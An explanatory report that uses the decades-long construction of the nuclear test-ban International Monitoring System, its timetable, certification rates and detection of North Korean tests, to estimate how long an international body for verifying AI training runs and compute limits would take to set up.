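# The build-out of the nuclear test-ban monitoring network as a guide to how fast AI monitoring could be set up

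## The test-ban monitoring network and its proposed AI counterpart

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. The states that signed it have spent almost three decades building the International Monitoring System (IMS), a worldwide network of sensors to detect them. The treaty has never become legally binding, but governments have received data from the network since 2000.

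Some researchers who study the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) draw on nuclear arms control because they face a similar problem. If states ever agree to limit the training of powerful AI systems, each will want to know whether the others are complying, and an international organisation may have to check. Setting up that organisation would take time, and AI would keep changing while it was being built. The International Monitoring System (IMS) for the nuclear test ban has a long and well-documented construction record, so it is a natural basis for estimating how long this would take.

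### What the treaty bans

Under Article I, which the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) reproduces with the rest of the text, each member state promises not to test nuclear weapons or set off a nuclear explosion of any other kind. It must also prevent such explosions anywhere under its control, and it may not encourage or take part in anyone else's. The ban has no minimum size and makes no exception for civil uses, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). (CTBTO stands for Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, the name under which the network's operators publish.)

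An older treaty, in force since 1963, had banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It pushed testing underground, as Oleson explains in *Beyond the bomb* (2015). Its negotiators had tried for a complete ban but gave it up because the Soviet Union and the Western powers could not agree on how to verify one, so verification was a central problem long before 1996.

Testing has since become rare. CTBTO (2026) counts more than 2,000 tests in the five decades before the treaty opened for signature and only ten occasions since, with North Korea the only country to test this century. CTBTO credits the treaty with creating a norm against testing, but the end of the Cold War and the moratoria that Moscow and Washington declared several years before the treaty must have contributed too.

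### From a sensor to a government

When complete, the IMS will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, as CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System* describes it. The stations use four methods:

- Seismic stations measure shock waves in the ground, and are the main means of detecting an underground test. They are also the fastest, registering an event within seconds to tens of minutes.
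- Hydroacoustic stations pick up sound waves in the ocean. Water carries sound so well, especially in a layer about a kilometre down, that eleven stations are enough for all the world's oceans.
- Infrasound stations record tiny changes in air pressure from sound too low for human ears. Such waves can circle the globe in about 40 hours.
- Radionuclide stations collect air and search it for the radioactive particles and gases that a nuclear explosion releases. The laboratories analyse samples from these stations.

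Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound data can show that something large happened, where and when, but only radionuclides can show that it was nuclear. Most radioactive products of a nuclear explosion react chemically or cling to dust, and may stay trapped in the ground after an underground test. Xenon, a gas that hardly reacts with anything, is among the most likely to escape, so some radionuclide stations have special equipment to detect it. Radionuclides can take days or weeks to reach a station because the wind has to carry them there.

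Each station adds a digital signature to its data so that the recipient can tell whether they have been altered, and devices on the equipment housings reveal tampering. The data then travel over a closed satellite and land-based network to the International Data Centre in Vienna. According to Oleson, software there first picks out signals in the record of each seismic or acoustic station, then matches signals from different stations to estimate the time, place and size of the event that caused them. Analysts check the results, correct errors, add events that the software missed and issue a daily bulletin. In 2015 they reviewed roughly 100 to 300 new events on an ordinary day, nearly all of them earthquakes or other seismic disturbances.

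A further step screens out events that look natural. A seismic event hundreds of kilometres underground, for example, cannot be a bomb, because nobody can drill that deep. Governments receive the bulletins and can also get the raw data, free of charge.

The centre reports an event's size and location, with the uncertainties. Under the treaty's Protocol, which is among the documents in the U.S. Department of State's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, the member states make the final judgement on the nature of any event. "We don't decide whether an event is nuclear or non-nuclear in nature," Randy Bell, then the centre's director, told Oleson. Governments also decide whether anyone broke the treaty, and they may use their own intelligence in making both judgements.

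North Korea's test of 12 February 2013 shows each stage of detection. Dozens of seismic stations registered the shock, and infrasound stations in the region also detected the blast. Member states received the first data within hours. Weeks later, a radionuclide station at Takasaki in Japan detected radioactive xenon, and wind modelling suggested that the gas had probably escaped at about the place and time of the test. The network has detected all six tests that North Korea has announced. That is a good record, but it is weaker evidence of how well the network would detect a small explosion that a state tried to hide.

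The test-ban signatories had to agree on how to locate and describe events, which is hard enough, but they left judgements about violations to the states and so never had to agree on a procedure for officials in Vienna to make them. States setting up an AI monitoring body that ruled on violations would have to negotiate such a procedure as well.

### How a preparatory body came to run the network

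A treaty usually binds states only after it enters into force. This one has an unusually demanding rule: it enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it, or formally consented to be bound. These are the states that took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. The rule ensures that the treaty, once in force, would cover every state with an obvious technical base for a bomb, but it also allows any one of the 44 to keep the treaty from entering into force.

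By July 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, by CTBTO's count. It still lacked ratification from nine of the 44 states it needs to enter into force: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed it either. Russia ratified it but revoked its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Since 1999, the ratifying states have held a conference every two years on how to speed up the remaining ratifications.

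The network exists anyway because Article IV requires the verification system to be capable of doing its job on the day the treaty enters into force. The organisation that the treaty creates could not build the system beforehand, because it comes into being only when the treaty enters into force. The signatories solved this problem on 19 November 1996 by creating a Preparatory Commission through a separate founding text, CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996).

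The resolution gave the Preparatory Commission the standing of an international organisation, with power to make agreements. It required all signatories to share the costs every year. It also required the Commission to develop and test the IMS and the International Data Centre and, before their formal commissioning, to operate both "provisionally as necessary". It set no closing date for the Commission, which lasts until the end of the first conference of the treaty's member states. That conference cannot meet until the treaty enters into force, so a body that its founders meant to be temporary has in practice become the permanent operator.

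Two features made this arrangement workable. First, states join the Commission by signing the treaty, as CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission* explains, so the United States and China are members and owe contributions although neither has ratified it. Second, the stations belong to the states that host them, so a willing government can put a seismometer on its own soil and send the readings to Vienna before the treaty is in force, once it has settled terms with the Commission, ideally in a formal facility agreement.

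Parts of the verification system do not work until the treaty is in force. Until then, no one can demand an on-site inspection, the treaty's means of settling a doubtful case, and the treaty provides no legal basis for penalties. Lassina Zerbo, who headed the secretariat in 2015, told Oleson that it was running the network "as if we were into force". That was a fair description of detection, but less so of everything that should follow a detection.

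### What an AI monitoring body would watch

Advanced AI systems are machine-learning models, programs that acquire their abilities by processing enormous amounts of data in a long calculation called a training run. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips working at once, which companies house in large buildings, here called AI data centres. The computing power involved is usually called "compute". An AI monitoring body would try to find out where the chips are and what large amounts of compute are being used for, above all whether a big training run is under way and whether it follows the agreed rules.

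In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) gives examples of such rules without endorsing them. States might require developers to stop training a large model once its ability to mount cyberattacks reached a set level on an objective test. Or they might require an independent safety auditor's approval before any training run with certain high-risk characteristics, which could include using compute above some high threshold.

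Compute attracts this attention because it is the most physical ingredient of AI. A person can copy an algorithm or a data set in minutes and carry it over a border unnoticed, but thousands of advanced chips need a building, a lot of electricity and a supplier, and an inspector can count them. Baker limits the study to training on industrial-scale collections of specialised chips, largely because verification there looks relatively tractable and increasingly important.

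A known weakness of this approach is that a fixed compute threshold would miss more risky work each year, as better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Baker proposes that states keep adjusting the threshold. Baker's estimate of what inspections would cost also assumes that developers could not evade the rules by using ordinary commercial chips. Both points are reasons to set up a monitoring body quickly. If it took many years, risky work might no longer need the facilities the body had learned to inspect.

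### The comparison with nuclear verification

Other writers had used nuclear arms control as a case study for AI governance before 2023, but Baker found none that had looked closely at verification. Baker's study covers three families of agreement. In the first, international inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. In the second, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) limited their missiles and checked each other's compliance by satellite and, in the stronger treaties, by inspection. The third is the test bans, whose most developed monitoring system is the IMS.

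Baker finds that the strongest widely used system in each family has had no known major failure. Weaker predecessors did fail, such as when inspectors assigned to check declared nuclear sites missed secret ones in Iraq, Libya and elsewhere. Baker concludes that the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI agreement could fall to a level that states have managed before, if two preparations come first. One is to develop secure, affordable ways to check AI chips without exposing the owner's secrets. The other is to build "an initial, incomplete verification system" whose gaps states can close quickly once the political will exists.

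The Preparatory Commission looks like a working example of that second preparation. States that could not bring a treaty into force still paid for a partial system and used it. But in thirty years the will to bring the treaty into force has not appeared, which suggests that an incomplete system may stay incomplete.

A more basic difference is that an explosion sends physical evidence across borders. The station at Takasaki needed no permission from North Korea, which has never signed the treaty. A training run gives off nothing comparable. A satellite may find the data center, and the power lines and cooling plant may reveal its size, but nobody outside can tell what the chips are calculating. An AI monitoring body would need people or devices inside the facilities of the states and companies it was checking, which is why Baker's proposals for AI borrow more from nuclear inspections than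 from remote sensing. In 2023 Baker also thought that states would probably accept a smaller verification burden for AI than for nuclear weapons because they gave AI security a lower priority, but acknowledged that this could change as the risks became more pressing.

The starting points also differ. Before the Commission began in 1996, an international Group of Scientific Experts had been running technical trials, and the founding resolution instructed the Commission to take over the latest trial and carry it into the new network without a break. The corresponding methods for AI chips still needed research when Baker wrote.

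The IMS is a poor model for how to detect a forbidden training run, but it can help forecast how long the institutional work of monitoring would take. That work includes winning the consent of dozens of host governments, raising money from the members every year, certifying equipment to a common standard and getting a data centre to produce reports that rivals will all accept. An AI monitoring body would face some version of each task. It would not have to lay cables on the sea floor or build stations in Antarctica, but it would have to gain access to private companies' facilities. Oleson reports that the planners of the test-ban network expected about three years of preparation. The network was still unfinished at the end of 2025. A forecast for AI monitoring depends on how much of that time went into work that an AI monitoring body would have to repeat, and on how well one network's construction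 time predicts another's.

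## The construction schedule: the 1997 plan and what happened

The Preparatory Commission's secretariat started work in Vienna in March 1997. By mid-May, Working Group B, the Commission's committee on verification, had given the signatory states a schedule, which forms part of CTBTO's *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997). The Commission adopted the schedule that month.

The schedule gave durations only for the International Data Centre. For the stations, the group listed seven steps, from the first site surveys to full availability, but gave no dates. A delay can therefore be calculated only for the International Data Centre. The best evidence of the stations' progress is the number that the Commission certified each year.

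### The timetable for the International Data Centre

The planners divided the work into seven phases and estimated how long each of the first six would take, counting from 1 April 1997. The date ranges in the last column come from adding up the shortest estimates and the longest estimates separately.

| Phase | Main work | Planned length | Planned end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Design, planning and remodelling of the premises | 4–6 months | August to October 1997 |
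| 2 | First computers and communications links | 4–6 months | December 1997 to April 1998 |
| 3 | First operations in Vienna | 3–6 months | March to October 1998 |
| 4 | Initial testing | 4–6 months | July 1998 to April 1999 |
| 5 | Full-scale testing | 4–6 months | November 1998 to October 1999 |
| 6 | Validation and acceptance | 2–4 months | January 1999 to February 2000 |
| 7 | Available for full operation | Open | None |

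Formal acceptance was therefore due after 21 to 34 months, which agrees with the roughly three years of preparation that Oleson describes. The plan set no length for Phase 7 because nobody knew when the treaty would enter into force.

The planners had some grounds for their timetable, though it now looks very optimistic. A prototype data centre in Arlington, Virginia, was already processing data from international trials. Its staff were to finish the software and hand it over in four releases, one at the start of each phase from 3 to 6. The staff in Vienna would grow from 8 people to 85, and then to 123 for full operation. Towards the end of phase 5, Vienna would take over Arlington's job of distributing data to governments.

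The planners warned that technical difficulties and a shortage of money could alter the plan, and that the length of the first two phases depended on how fast the Commission made decisions. For acceptance in phase 6, the International Data Centre needed to be receiving data from "many" sites, not all, over the new communications network, and a separate test plan would set the exact conditions. So the gaps in the station network cannot fully explain why acceptance has still not happened.

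### How the timetable slipped

The early work kept roughly to schedule. The planners had scheduled the contract award for a worldwide satellite network for phase 3, which was to end by October 1998. The Commission signed the contract in September 1998, CTBTO reported in July 2001.

The second software release then allowed Vienna to start distributing data and bulletins to governments in February 2000, about four months after the plan's deadline of October 1999. That is a small delay for a new international organisation running a new kind of system.

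Vienna had reached this point out of sequence, however, because it began distributing data before finishing the initial tests. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2001* (2022) places the end of phase 4 in 2001, around two years after the latest planned date. The third software release, due at the start of phase 5, went into service in May 2001, also about two years late.

The Commission has not completed a phase since, but it did keep testing and improving the system. In 2005 it ran a first system-wide performance test with 163 stations, about half the network, and five laboratories. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2005* (2022) describes the result as a baseline for measuring later improvements, a more modest purpose than acceptance. That year the secretariat also reduced the share of false events in the software's automatic lists from 69 to 50 per cent, measured against the bulletin that analysts had reviewed.

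Twenty years later, the Commission was still preparing for phase 6. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), staff and national experts finished reporting on a trial called the 2024 Experiment and continued to draft the plan for the acceptance test. The Commission then called an online meeting for 8 to 10 April 2026. The agenda in CTBTO's *Technical Meeting on the IDC Validation and Acceptance Test Plan (Virtual)* included comments on revision 6.0 of the plan, preparations for a 2026 Experiment and first ideas for the next one. Under the 1997 timetable, the final version of the test plan was due by October 1999. Phase 5, which the planners expected to take four to six months, has lasted more than 24 years.

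The International Data Centre has kept changing its software in that time, which probably makes acceptance harder to reach, because each change can require the experts to revise the tests as well. Its staff have been re-engineering the software for the seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound data since 2019. In 2025 Working Group B approved a machine-learning program as the new starting point for the analysts' work.

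### How fast the Commission certified stations

Before the Commission certifies a station, it settles the legal terms with the host state, and a team surveys the site. Contractors or national institutes then prepare the ground, install the equipment and test it. To be certified, the station must meet every specification, including digitally signed data and a direct link to Vienna.

A station can produce useful readings long before it is certified. At the end of 2000, 98 of the 321 planned stations were in place or nearly met the specifications, but the Commission had certified only 11, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2000*.

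| Date | Certified during the year | Stations | Laboratories | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2000 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Mid-2001 | – | 12 | – | – |
| End of 2001 | 13 | 23 | 1 | 24 |
| End of 2002 | 23 | 46 | 1 | 47 |
| End of 2003 | 36 | 79 | 4 | 83 |
| End of 2004 | 41 | 119 | 5 | 124 |
| End of 2005 | 38 | 156 | 6 | 162 |
| End of 2006 | 31 | 184 | 9 | 193 |
| End of 2007 | 31 | 214 | 10 | 224 |
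| End of 2008 | 21 | 235 | 10 | 245 |
| February 2013 | – | – | – | 274 |
| End of 2019 | – | – | – | 300 |
| End of 2025 | 1 | 293 | 14 | 307 |

Annual certifications rose from 23 in 2002 (CTBTO, 2022) to 36 in 2003 (CTBTO, 2004) and peaked at 41 in 2004 (CTBTO, 2022). They fell gradually at first, to 31 in both 2006 (CTBTO, *Annual Report 2006*, 2022) and 2007 (CTBTO, *Annual Report 2007*, 2008), then to 21 in 2008 (CTBTO, *Annual Report 2008*, 2009). The Commission added only 29 facilities between the end of 2008 and February 2013, so no year in that period can have come near 41.

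The Commission certified about 23 facilities a year from mid-2001 to February 2013, and has certified under 3 a year since then. The work had already slowed before 2013, from almost 32 certifications a year between 2002 and 2008 to about 7 a year from then until early 2013. Since the end of 2019 the rate has been roughly one a year. The Commission took about nine years to certify half of the 337 facilities and had certified four-fifths by the sixteenth year, but after more than 22 years it had still not reached nine-tenths.

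Certification started slowly. In July 2001 the secretariat expected to certify up to 20 more stations by the end of the year, but it certified only about a dozen. Its main technical explanation was that some types of station and instrument were going through certification for the first time, and staff had to resolve various problems before they could approve them. The secretariat expected later certifications to go more smoothly, and the figures for the next three years suggest that it was right.

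The middle years were fast because the Commission was building all four kinds of station at once. CTBTO's *International Monitoring System station certifications in 2003* lists fourteen seismic stations, one hydroacoustic, seven infrasound and eleven radionuclide for that year, plus three laboratories. Construction then sped up further. In late 2005, the secretariat's incoming head said that 115 stations had been installed over the previous two years, practically doubling the number in place (quoted in CTBTO 2022).

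Some of the speed also came from working through a backlog. At the end of 2004, 86 stations had their equipment in place but no certificate. That number fell to 29 by the end of 2008 and to eight by the end of 2025. Many of the stations certified in the best years had therefore been built in earlier years. Once the backlog had shrunk, the number of certified stations could grow only as fast as new ones were built.

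Certification slowed after 2008 by more than the shrinking number of remaining facilities can explain. From 2004 to 2008, the Commission each year certified between 16 and 22 per cent of the facilities that were uncertified when the year began. At 18 per cent a year, the number left would have fallen from 92 at the end of 2008 to about three by the end of 2025, but 30 were still uncertified at that point.

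The remaining facilities must therefore have been harder to finish than the earlier ones, for technical or political reasons particular to their sites. For example, the equipment at the infrasound station in Guadeloupe had been in place since 2009, but the station had still not been certified when the number of certified facilities reached 300 at the end of 2019, according to *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*.

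The average certification rate over the whole period is a poor guide for planning a new monitoring body, which would be unlikely to certify facilities at a constant rate. If it followed the same pattern, it would spend several years learning how to approve the first few, then make quick progress for about seven years, and then be left with a small group of sites that might take decades.

### The network at the end of 2025

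Under the treaty, 50 primary seismic stations send data to Vienna continuously, and 120 auxiliary stations supply it on request. The table shows the progress made on each part of the network by 31 December 2025.

| Station type | Planned | Certified | Installed, not certified | Under construction | Contract under negotiation | Not started |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
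| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| All stations | 321 | 293 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 13 |

With 14 of the 16 laboratories, this makes 307 certified facilities out of 337, or 91 per cent. Only the hydroacoustic network is complete. It is the smallest, with eleven stations, but it includes the most expensive type of station in the system, which uses microphones on cables under the sea. The Commission had certified ten of the eleven by the end of 2007. It was evidently able to finish costly engineering in difficult places when there were few sites and it could reach all of them.

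Work has not begun on 13 of the 20 stations that are not yet in place. The number of stations where work had not begun was 95 at the end of 2001, 40 at the end of 2005 and 27 at the end of 2008, so work has started on new stations less often over time. In 2025 the Commission certified one infrasound station, in China, and construction started on another.

The network is also weaker at detecting radioactive gases, which the totals do not show. The treaty provides for equipment to detect xenon and similar gases at 40 of the radionuclide stations, but a station can be certified for detecting particles without it. By the end of 2025, 32 of these gas systems were in place and 26 were certified. Only five laboratories were certified to analyse the gases. Gas detection is important because an underground test may release little other radioactive material.

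A certificate also doesn't guarantee that a station is working on a given day. Much of the equipment is now old, and in 2025 the Commission worked on 62 projects to replace or renovate major parts of certified stations. It also made 18 urgent purchases for stations that were out of action or close to it, including Takasaki, which had detected North Korea's 2013 test. In 2026 the Commission plans to repair the undersea cable for the northern part of the hydroacoustic station at Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean. A network that takes this long to build begins to wear out before it is finished, so its operators have to repair old stations while they are still building new ones.

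### Why both "three years" and "thirty years" are correct

The network gave governments usable data within three years, but after almost thirty years some planned parts are still not in place or have not passed their tests. Accounts of how long it took differ depending on which of these milestones they use. The first data arrived in February 2000, 34 months after the starting date in the 1997 plan. By coincidence, that was also the latest date on which the planners had expected the whole International Data Centre to be ready for acceptance.

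The data governments received at that stage were useful but rough. In March 2000, CTBTO announced that it could distribute raw and processed data from Vienna seven days a week. It said that the International Data Centre was 50 per cent complete and that 15 per cent of the network, or about 48 stations, met its specifications. Yet 100 stations were already supplying data, 82 of them seismic, hydroacoustic or infrasound and 18 radionuclide.

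The difference came mostly from seismology. A quick first service depended on earthquake stations that universities and governments had been running for decades, many of which could send readings to Vienna before they were upgraded. Even in mid-2001, about 50 additional stations, mainly seismic, were still sending their data through the prototype centre in Virginia. The Commission had to build all of the infrasound and radionuclide stations from nothing.

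This early distribution was large, although the Commission called it a test. In 2000 the analyst-reviewed bulletins covered 18,218 events, and the International Data Centre sent out more than 200,000 data products and segments. By mid-2001, 48 states had nominated 340 people to use the service. By the end of 2004 there were 668 authorised users, when the Commission had certified little more than a third of the facilities. By the end of 2008 almost 1,100 people were using the data regularly and 110 countries had secure connections to Vienna, although the acceptance test was no nearer.

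## Choosing the date when a monitoring body counts as operational

The Preparatory Commission took about three years to give governments their first data, but scientists had already spent twenty years designing and testing the seismic part of the system. Anyone who uses the network as a precedent therefore has to choose a start date as well as an end date. Counting from 1976 instead of 1996 makes the time to first data about seven times longer.

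### Twenty years of preparation

Experts from East and West met in Geneva in 1958 to work out how to monitor a nuclear test ban. The British delegation proposed 160 to 170 control posts on land, according to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), but nobody built them. The experts kept meeting occasionally until 1973. Two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, then concluded that such meetings would not produce anything concrete and that the work needed a permanent group with a clear political mandate.

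On 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva, later renamed the Conference on Disarmament, created the Group of Scientific Experts to specify a worldwide network of seismic stations, the links for exchanging their data and the centres that would process them. Its first plans relied on the technology of the day, with an analyst at each station measuring the seismograms by eye and sending the results by telex. The group met until August 1996, but it had no treaty deadline for most of those twenty years, so the technical work could probably have been done faster.

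In late 1984 the group held its first worldwide test of whether countries could exchange such measurements routinely. Over two months, 75 stations in 37 countries sent their readings through the World Meteorological Organization's weather-data network. Centres in Washington, Moscow and Stockholm used the readings to locate earthquakes and sent lists of events back to the participants (Romney, Campanella and colleagues, 1986, *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment*). The Conference on Disarmament (1986) reported that the experts found the weather network carried the data reliably in many parts of the world and that most of their procedures worked. But delegations disagreed over whether to link this technical work to progress on a treaty.

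In the spring of 1991 the group ran a harder test, exchanging full seismic recordings as well as measurements taken from them. For 42 days, 34 countries supplied data from 60 stations, and four centres (Canberra had joined the other three) analysed the data and compared results. Only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins had appeared in all four centres' reports (Conference on Disarmament 1991). The bulletins generally arrived a day or two after the seven-day deadline, and a few were at least fifteen days late. The centres often disagreed about what had happened, though having parallel centres in rival countries may have been politically reassuring. By August 1992 the experts had decided that a future system should have a single data centre, more automatic analysis and better global coverage (Conference on Disarmament 1992).

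The third test tried the single-centre design at the prototype data centre in Arlington, Virginia. The test began full operation on 1 January 1995, and 60 countries took part. The prototype had to handle about ten times as much data as any existing seismic monitoring system. After a year and a half, the experts concluded in the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996) that one centre could collect, analyse and distribute the data on time. They also found that stations below their strict technical standards had still made an important contribution.

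Recruiting countries proved harder than running the centre. Ringdal (1996), in *Monitoring a CTBT*, wrote that reaching the planned participation took much longer than expected, and that money and technical help from other countries were essential to bringing in new members. Even so, by August 1996, a month before the treaty opened for signature, 70 of the 170 seismic stations planned for the IMS were taking part in the test.

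The prototype later processed data from all four kinds of station. Porth (1999), in *Prototype Center Paves Route for Monitoring Test Ban Treaty*, described it operating around the clock in October 1999, while the US Senate debated whether to ratify the treaty. Its continuous operation ended in February 2000, according to Console, the same month Vienna began distributing data. Vienna received the last of the prototype's software in early 2002, and many of the people who had trained in Arlington supported the new system. Vienna was therefore taking over an existing service more than starting a new one. If the prototype's service counts, the operational date moves back to January 1995, 18½ years after the experts' group began and almost two years before the Commission existed.

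Xenon detection had no such preparation, and it took much longer. According to CTBTO, no equipment on the market in 1997 met the network's minimum requirements, so the secretariat set up an international experiment to develop and test some. Nine years later, ten of the planned 40 systems were in place, all still experimental. This contrast with seismology suggests that 1996 is a fair start date only for monitoring methods that already work. For methods that still need research, a forecast should include some of the time that seismologists spent preparing before the treaty.

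### Five possible end dates

The table gives the time to each of five possible end dates, counted both from the creation of the Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976 and from the creation of the Preparatory Commission in November 1996.

| Meaning of "operational" | Date | From July 1976 | From November 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First service: governments receive usable data from Vienna | February 2000 | 23½ years | 3¼ years |
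| Proven detection: the network detects a real nuclear test | October 2006 | 30 years | 10 years |
| Near-complete coverage: 300 of 337 facilities certified | End of 2019 | 43½ years | 23 years |
| Formal acceptance: the whole system passes its tests | Not reached by 2026 | About 50 years so far | About 30 years so far |
| Entry into force: the treaty becomes binding | Not reached by 2026 | About 50 years so far | About 30 years so far |

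The date when service begins is the best guide to when governments start to benefit, but it is weak evidence of how well the system would catch a violation. A proven detection is stronger evidence of that, but its date depends on when a country conducts a nuclear test. No country did so between the start of service and October 2006, so the network may have been able to detect such an explosion years earlier. Ten years is therefore an upper limit on how long that ability took to build.

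The date of near-complete coverage depends on what counts as a finished station. At the end of 2006 the Commission had established 76 per cent of the planned stations but certified only 57 per cent, according to CTBTO (2007). Comparing forecasts made midway through construction therefore requires knowing which figure each forecaster used.

Formal acceptance and entry into force depend as much on government decisions as on equipment, and governments have used the data for more than 25 years without either step. Entry into force matters for measures that need legal authority, such as on-site inspections. According to Rudaw, Robert Floyd, the head of the Commission's secretariat, said in April 2026 that it was "quite unlikely" that any of the missing states would ratify alone.

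### What the North Korean tests proved

North Korea announced its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006. The Commission had certified 178 of its 337 facilities by that month, according to Scoop's 2007 press release *CTBTO Vs. System To Monitor Nuclear Test Ban*. Pearce reports in *North Korea* that less than 60 per cent of the stations were contributing data.

That was enough to locate the explosion. CTBTO (2007) reported that more than ten primary seismic stations detected it, and that governments had an automatic estimate of its time, place and magnitude in under two hours. The estimate placed the event within an area of 2,389 square kilometres. Analysts then added signals from more stations and reduced the area to 880 square kilometres, below the treaty's 1,000 limit for an on-site inspection. Governments received the reviewed result on 11 October. Over twenty seismic stations recorded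 the test, including one in South America, according to CTBTO's *2006 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test*.

The test was one of more than a hundred events in that day's bulletin. Pearce wrote that automatic screening left ten events it could not dismiss as natural or otherwise harmless, including the test. Governments knew which of the ten to look at because North Korea had announced the test. Without the announcement, they would have had more to investigate.

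Proof that the explosion was nuclear took longer. The nearest stations that sample the air for radioactive particles, in Japan and Alaska, found nothing, and laboratories found nothing when they remeasured the stations' filters. None of the ten xenon systems was close to North Korea. The secretariat's meteorologists calculated that wind would carry any escaped gas to the station at Yellowknife in northern Canada, about 7,500 kilometres away, and that levels there would peak on 23 and 27 October. Yellowknife recorded raised levels of xenon-133, a radioactive form of xenon, on 21 and 25 October.

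The two peaks were four days apart, as the model had predicted, but both came two days early. After ruling out other known sources nearer the station, CTBTO specialists concluded that the most realistic explanation was a release typical of a one-kiloton nuclear explosion in Korea. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT.) This is good evidence, but it depends heavily on wind modelling.

Staff had put other work aside to analyse the test quickly, and the Commission warned that this successful demonstration was valid only for an exceptional event. That limitation is serious because the system is meant to monitor continuously.

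Later tests showed that a larger network does not guarantee proof. The stations detected no xenon after North Korea's second test, in 2009, according to the Commission's release on Scoop, *CTBTO Detects Radioactivity Consistent with Nuclear Test*. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test* cites an estimate that North Korea contained over 99.9 per cent of the radioactive material. By 2013 the number of stations able to detect gases like xenon had grown from ten to 30, and one of them detected xenon after that year's test.

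North Korea's largest nuclear test was on 3 September 2017. WGBH (2017) reported that 36 seismic stations contributed to the first analysis and more than 100 recorded the explosion. A year earlier, 25 stations had contributed to the first detection of another test, according to CTBTO's *September 2016 DPRK Nuclear Test*. These figures are much higher than those for 2006, but they are poor evidence that the network had improved, because the explosions were also larger. Independent estimates put the 2017 test at 120 to 160 kilotons, more than a hundred times the size of the 2006 test, so many more of the distant stations could record it. The number of certified facilities is a better measure of progress. It rose by about half between October 2006 and February 2013 and kept growing after that.

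Confirmation from xenon was again slow. A month after the 2017 test, the Commission had not announced any, although South Korean monitors had reportedly detected xenon-133, according to Defense One's *North Korea Is Testing Not Just Bombs, But the Entire Global Nuclear Monitoring System* (2017). Such a delay hardly matters when a state has announced its test, but if the state denies testing, governments could spend weeks arguing about what they had detected.

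### The 500-tonne detection level

A monitoring system can also be operational for large violations but not for small ones. In April 2026 Floyd told reporters that the network would detect any nuclear explosion equal to 500 tonnes of TNT or more, about 2 to 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. Below that level, Floyd said, the Commission was "way less confident" and needed to do more work to convince governments that it would detect any test. Floyd repeated the 500-tonne figure that August in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future*.

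The treaty bans nuclear explosions of every size, including ones so small that the network might well miss them. In October 2025 President Trump claimed, without giving evidence, that Russia and China had carried out very small underground tests. The network's readings cannot settle such a claim. They were more useful when rumours spread that two tremors in northern Iran in late 2024 had been secret tests, because the Commission's analysts could show that both were entirely consistent with earthquakes.

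A state might also hide a larger explosion by setting it off in a big underground cavity, which muffles the shock. A 1969 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which Console summarises, had already identified muffling as a problem for detecting tests below one kiloton. The real detection level for muffled tests is probably higher than 500 tonnes.

Whether the gap matters depends on the system's purpose. Lassina Zerbo, Floyd's predecessor, told Oleson in 2015 that no test "relevant to the development of a nuclear weapon" would escape detection. If he was right, the network was already serving its most important purpose with about 85 per cent of its facilities certified, though under the treaty's wording it may never be fully operational.

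### The matching choice for AI

States negotiating an AI agreement would have to decide what its monitoring body must be able to detect before they rely on it. This depends on what the agreement forbids.

If an agreement only requires states to declare their largest AI data centres, the monitoring body needs to know where the big clusters of chips are. Even an incomplete list would be useful, as the seismic bulletins were in 2000, so the comparison should end at first service. It should probably start in 1996, because most of the work would be collecting declarations and checking them against other records.

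A ban on large training runs would require the body to spot undeclared runs, and partial coverage would help much less with that than it does with detecting nuclear tests. The test-ban network could detect the 2006 explosion with less than 60 per cent of its stations because seismic waves travel through the whole planet. A training run sends out no such signal, so a body with access to 60 per cent of the world's large clusters would learn very little about the other 40 per cent, and a state that wanted to cheat would use those. The test-ban network was proven to detect explosions 13 years before its coverage was nearly complete, but an AI monitoring body might need nearly complete coverage before anyone could trust it to detect a violation.

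A limit on the compute used in a training run is harder still to verify, because the body has to measure the run as well as find it. The Commission easily detected the 2017 nuclear test, but estimated its yield only as between 100 and 600 kilotons, as WGBH reported. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to limit their underground tests to 150 kilotons, and an estimate that wide could not have shown whether a test respected that limit. States that set a compute limit would need to agree in advance on a method of measurement and a margin of error. Governments have managed without formal acceptance in the test-ban network, but it could be essential for verifying a compute limit.

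The body might be unable to start looking for undeclared runs or measuring compute until a treaty in force or an interim agreement gave it a legal right to enter AI data centres. Both tasks also depend on technical methods that still needed research when Baker studied them in 2023, so a forecast that starts counting when states create the body would probably be too short.

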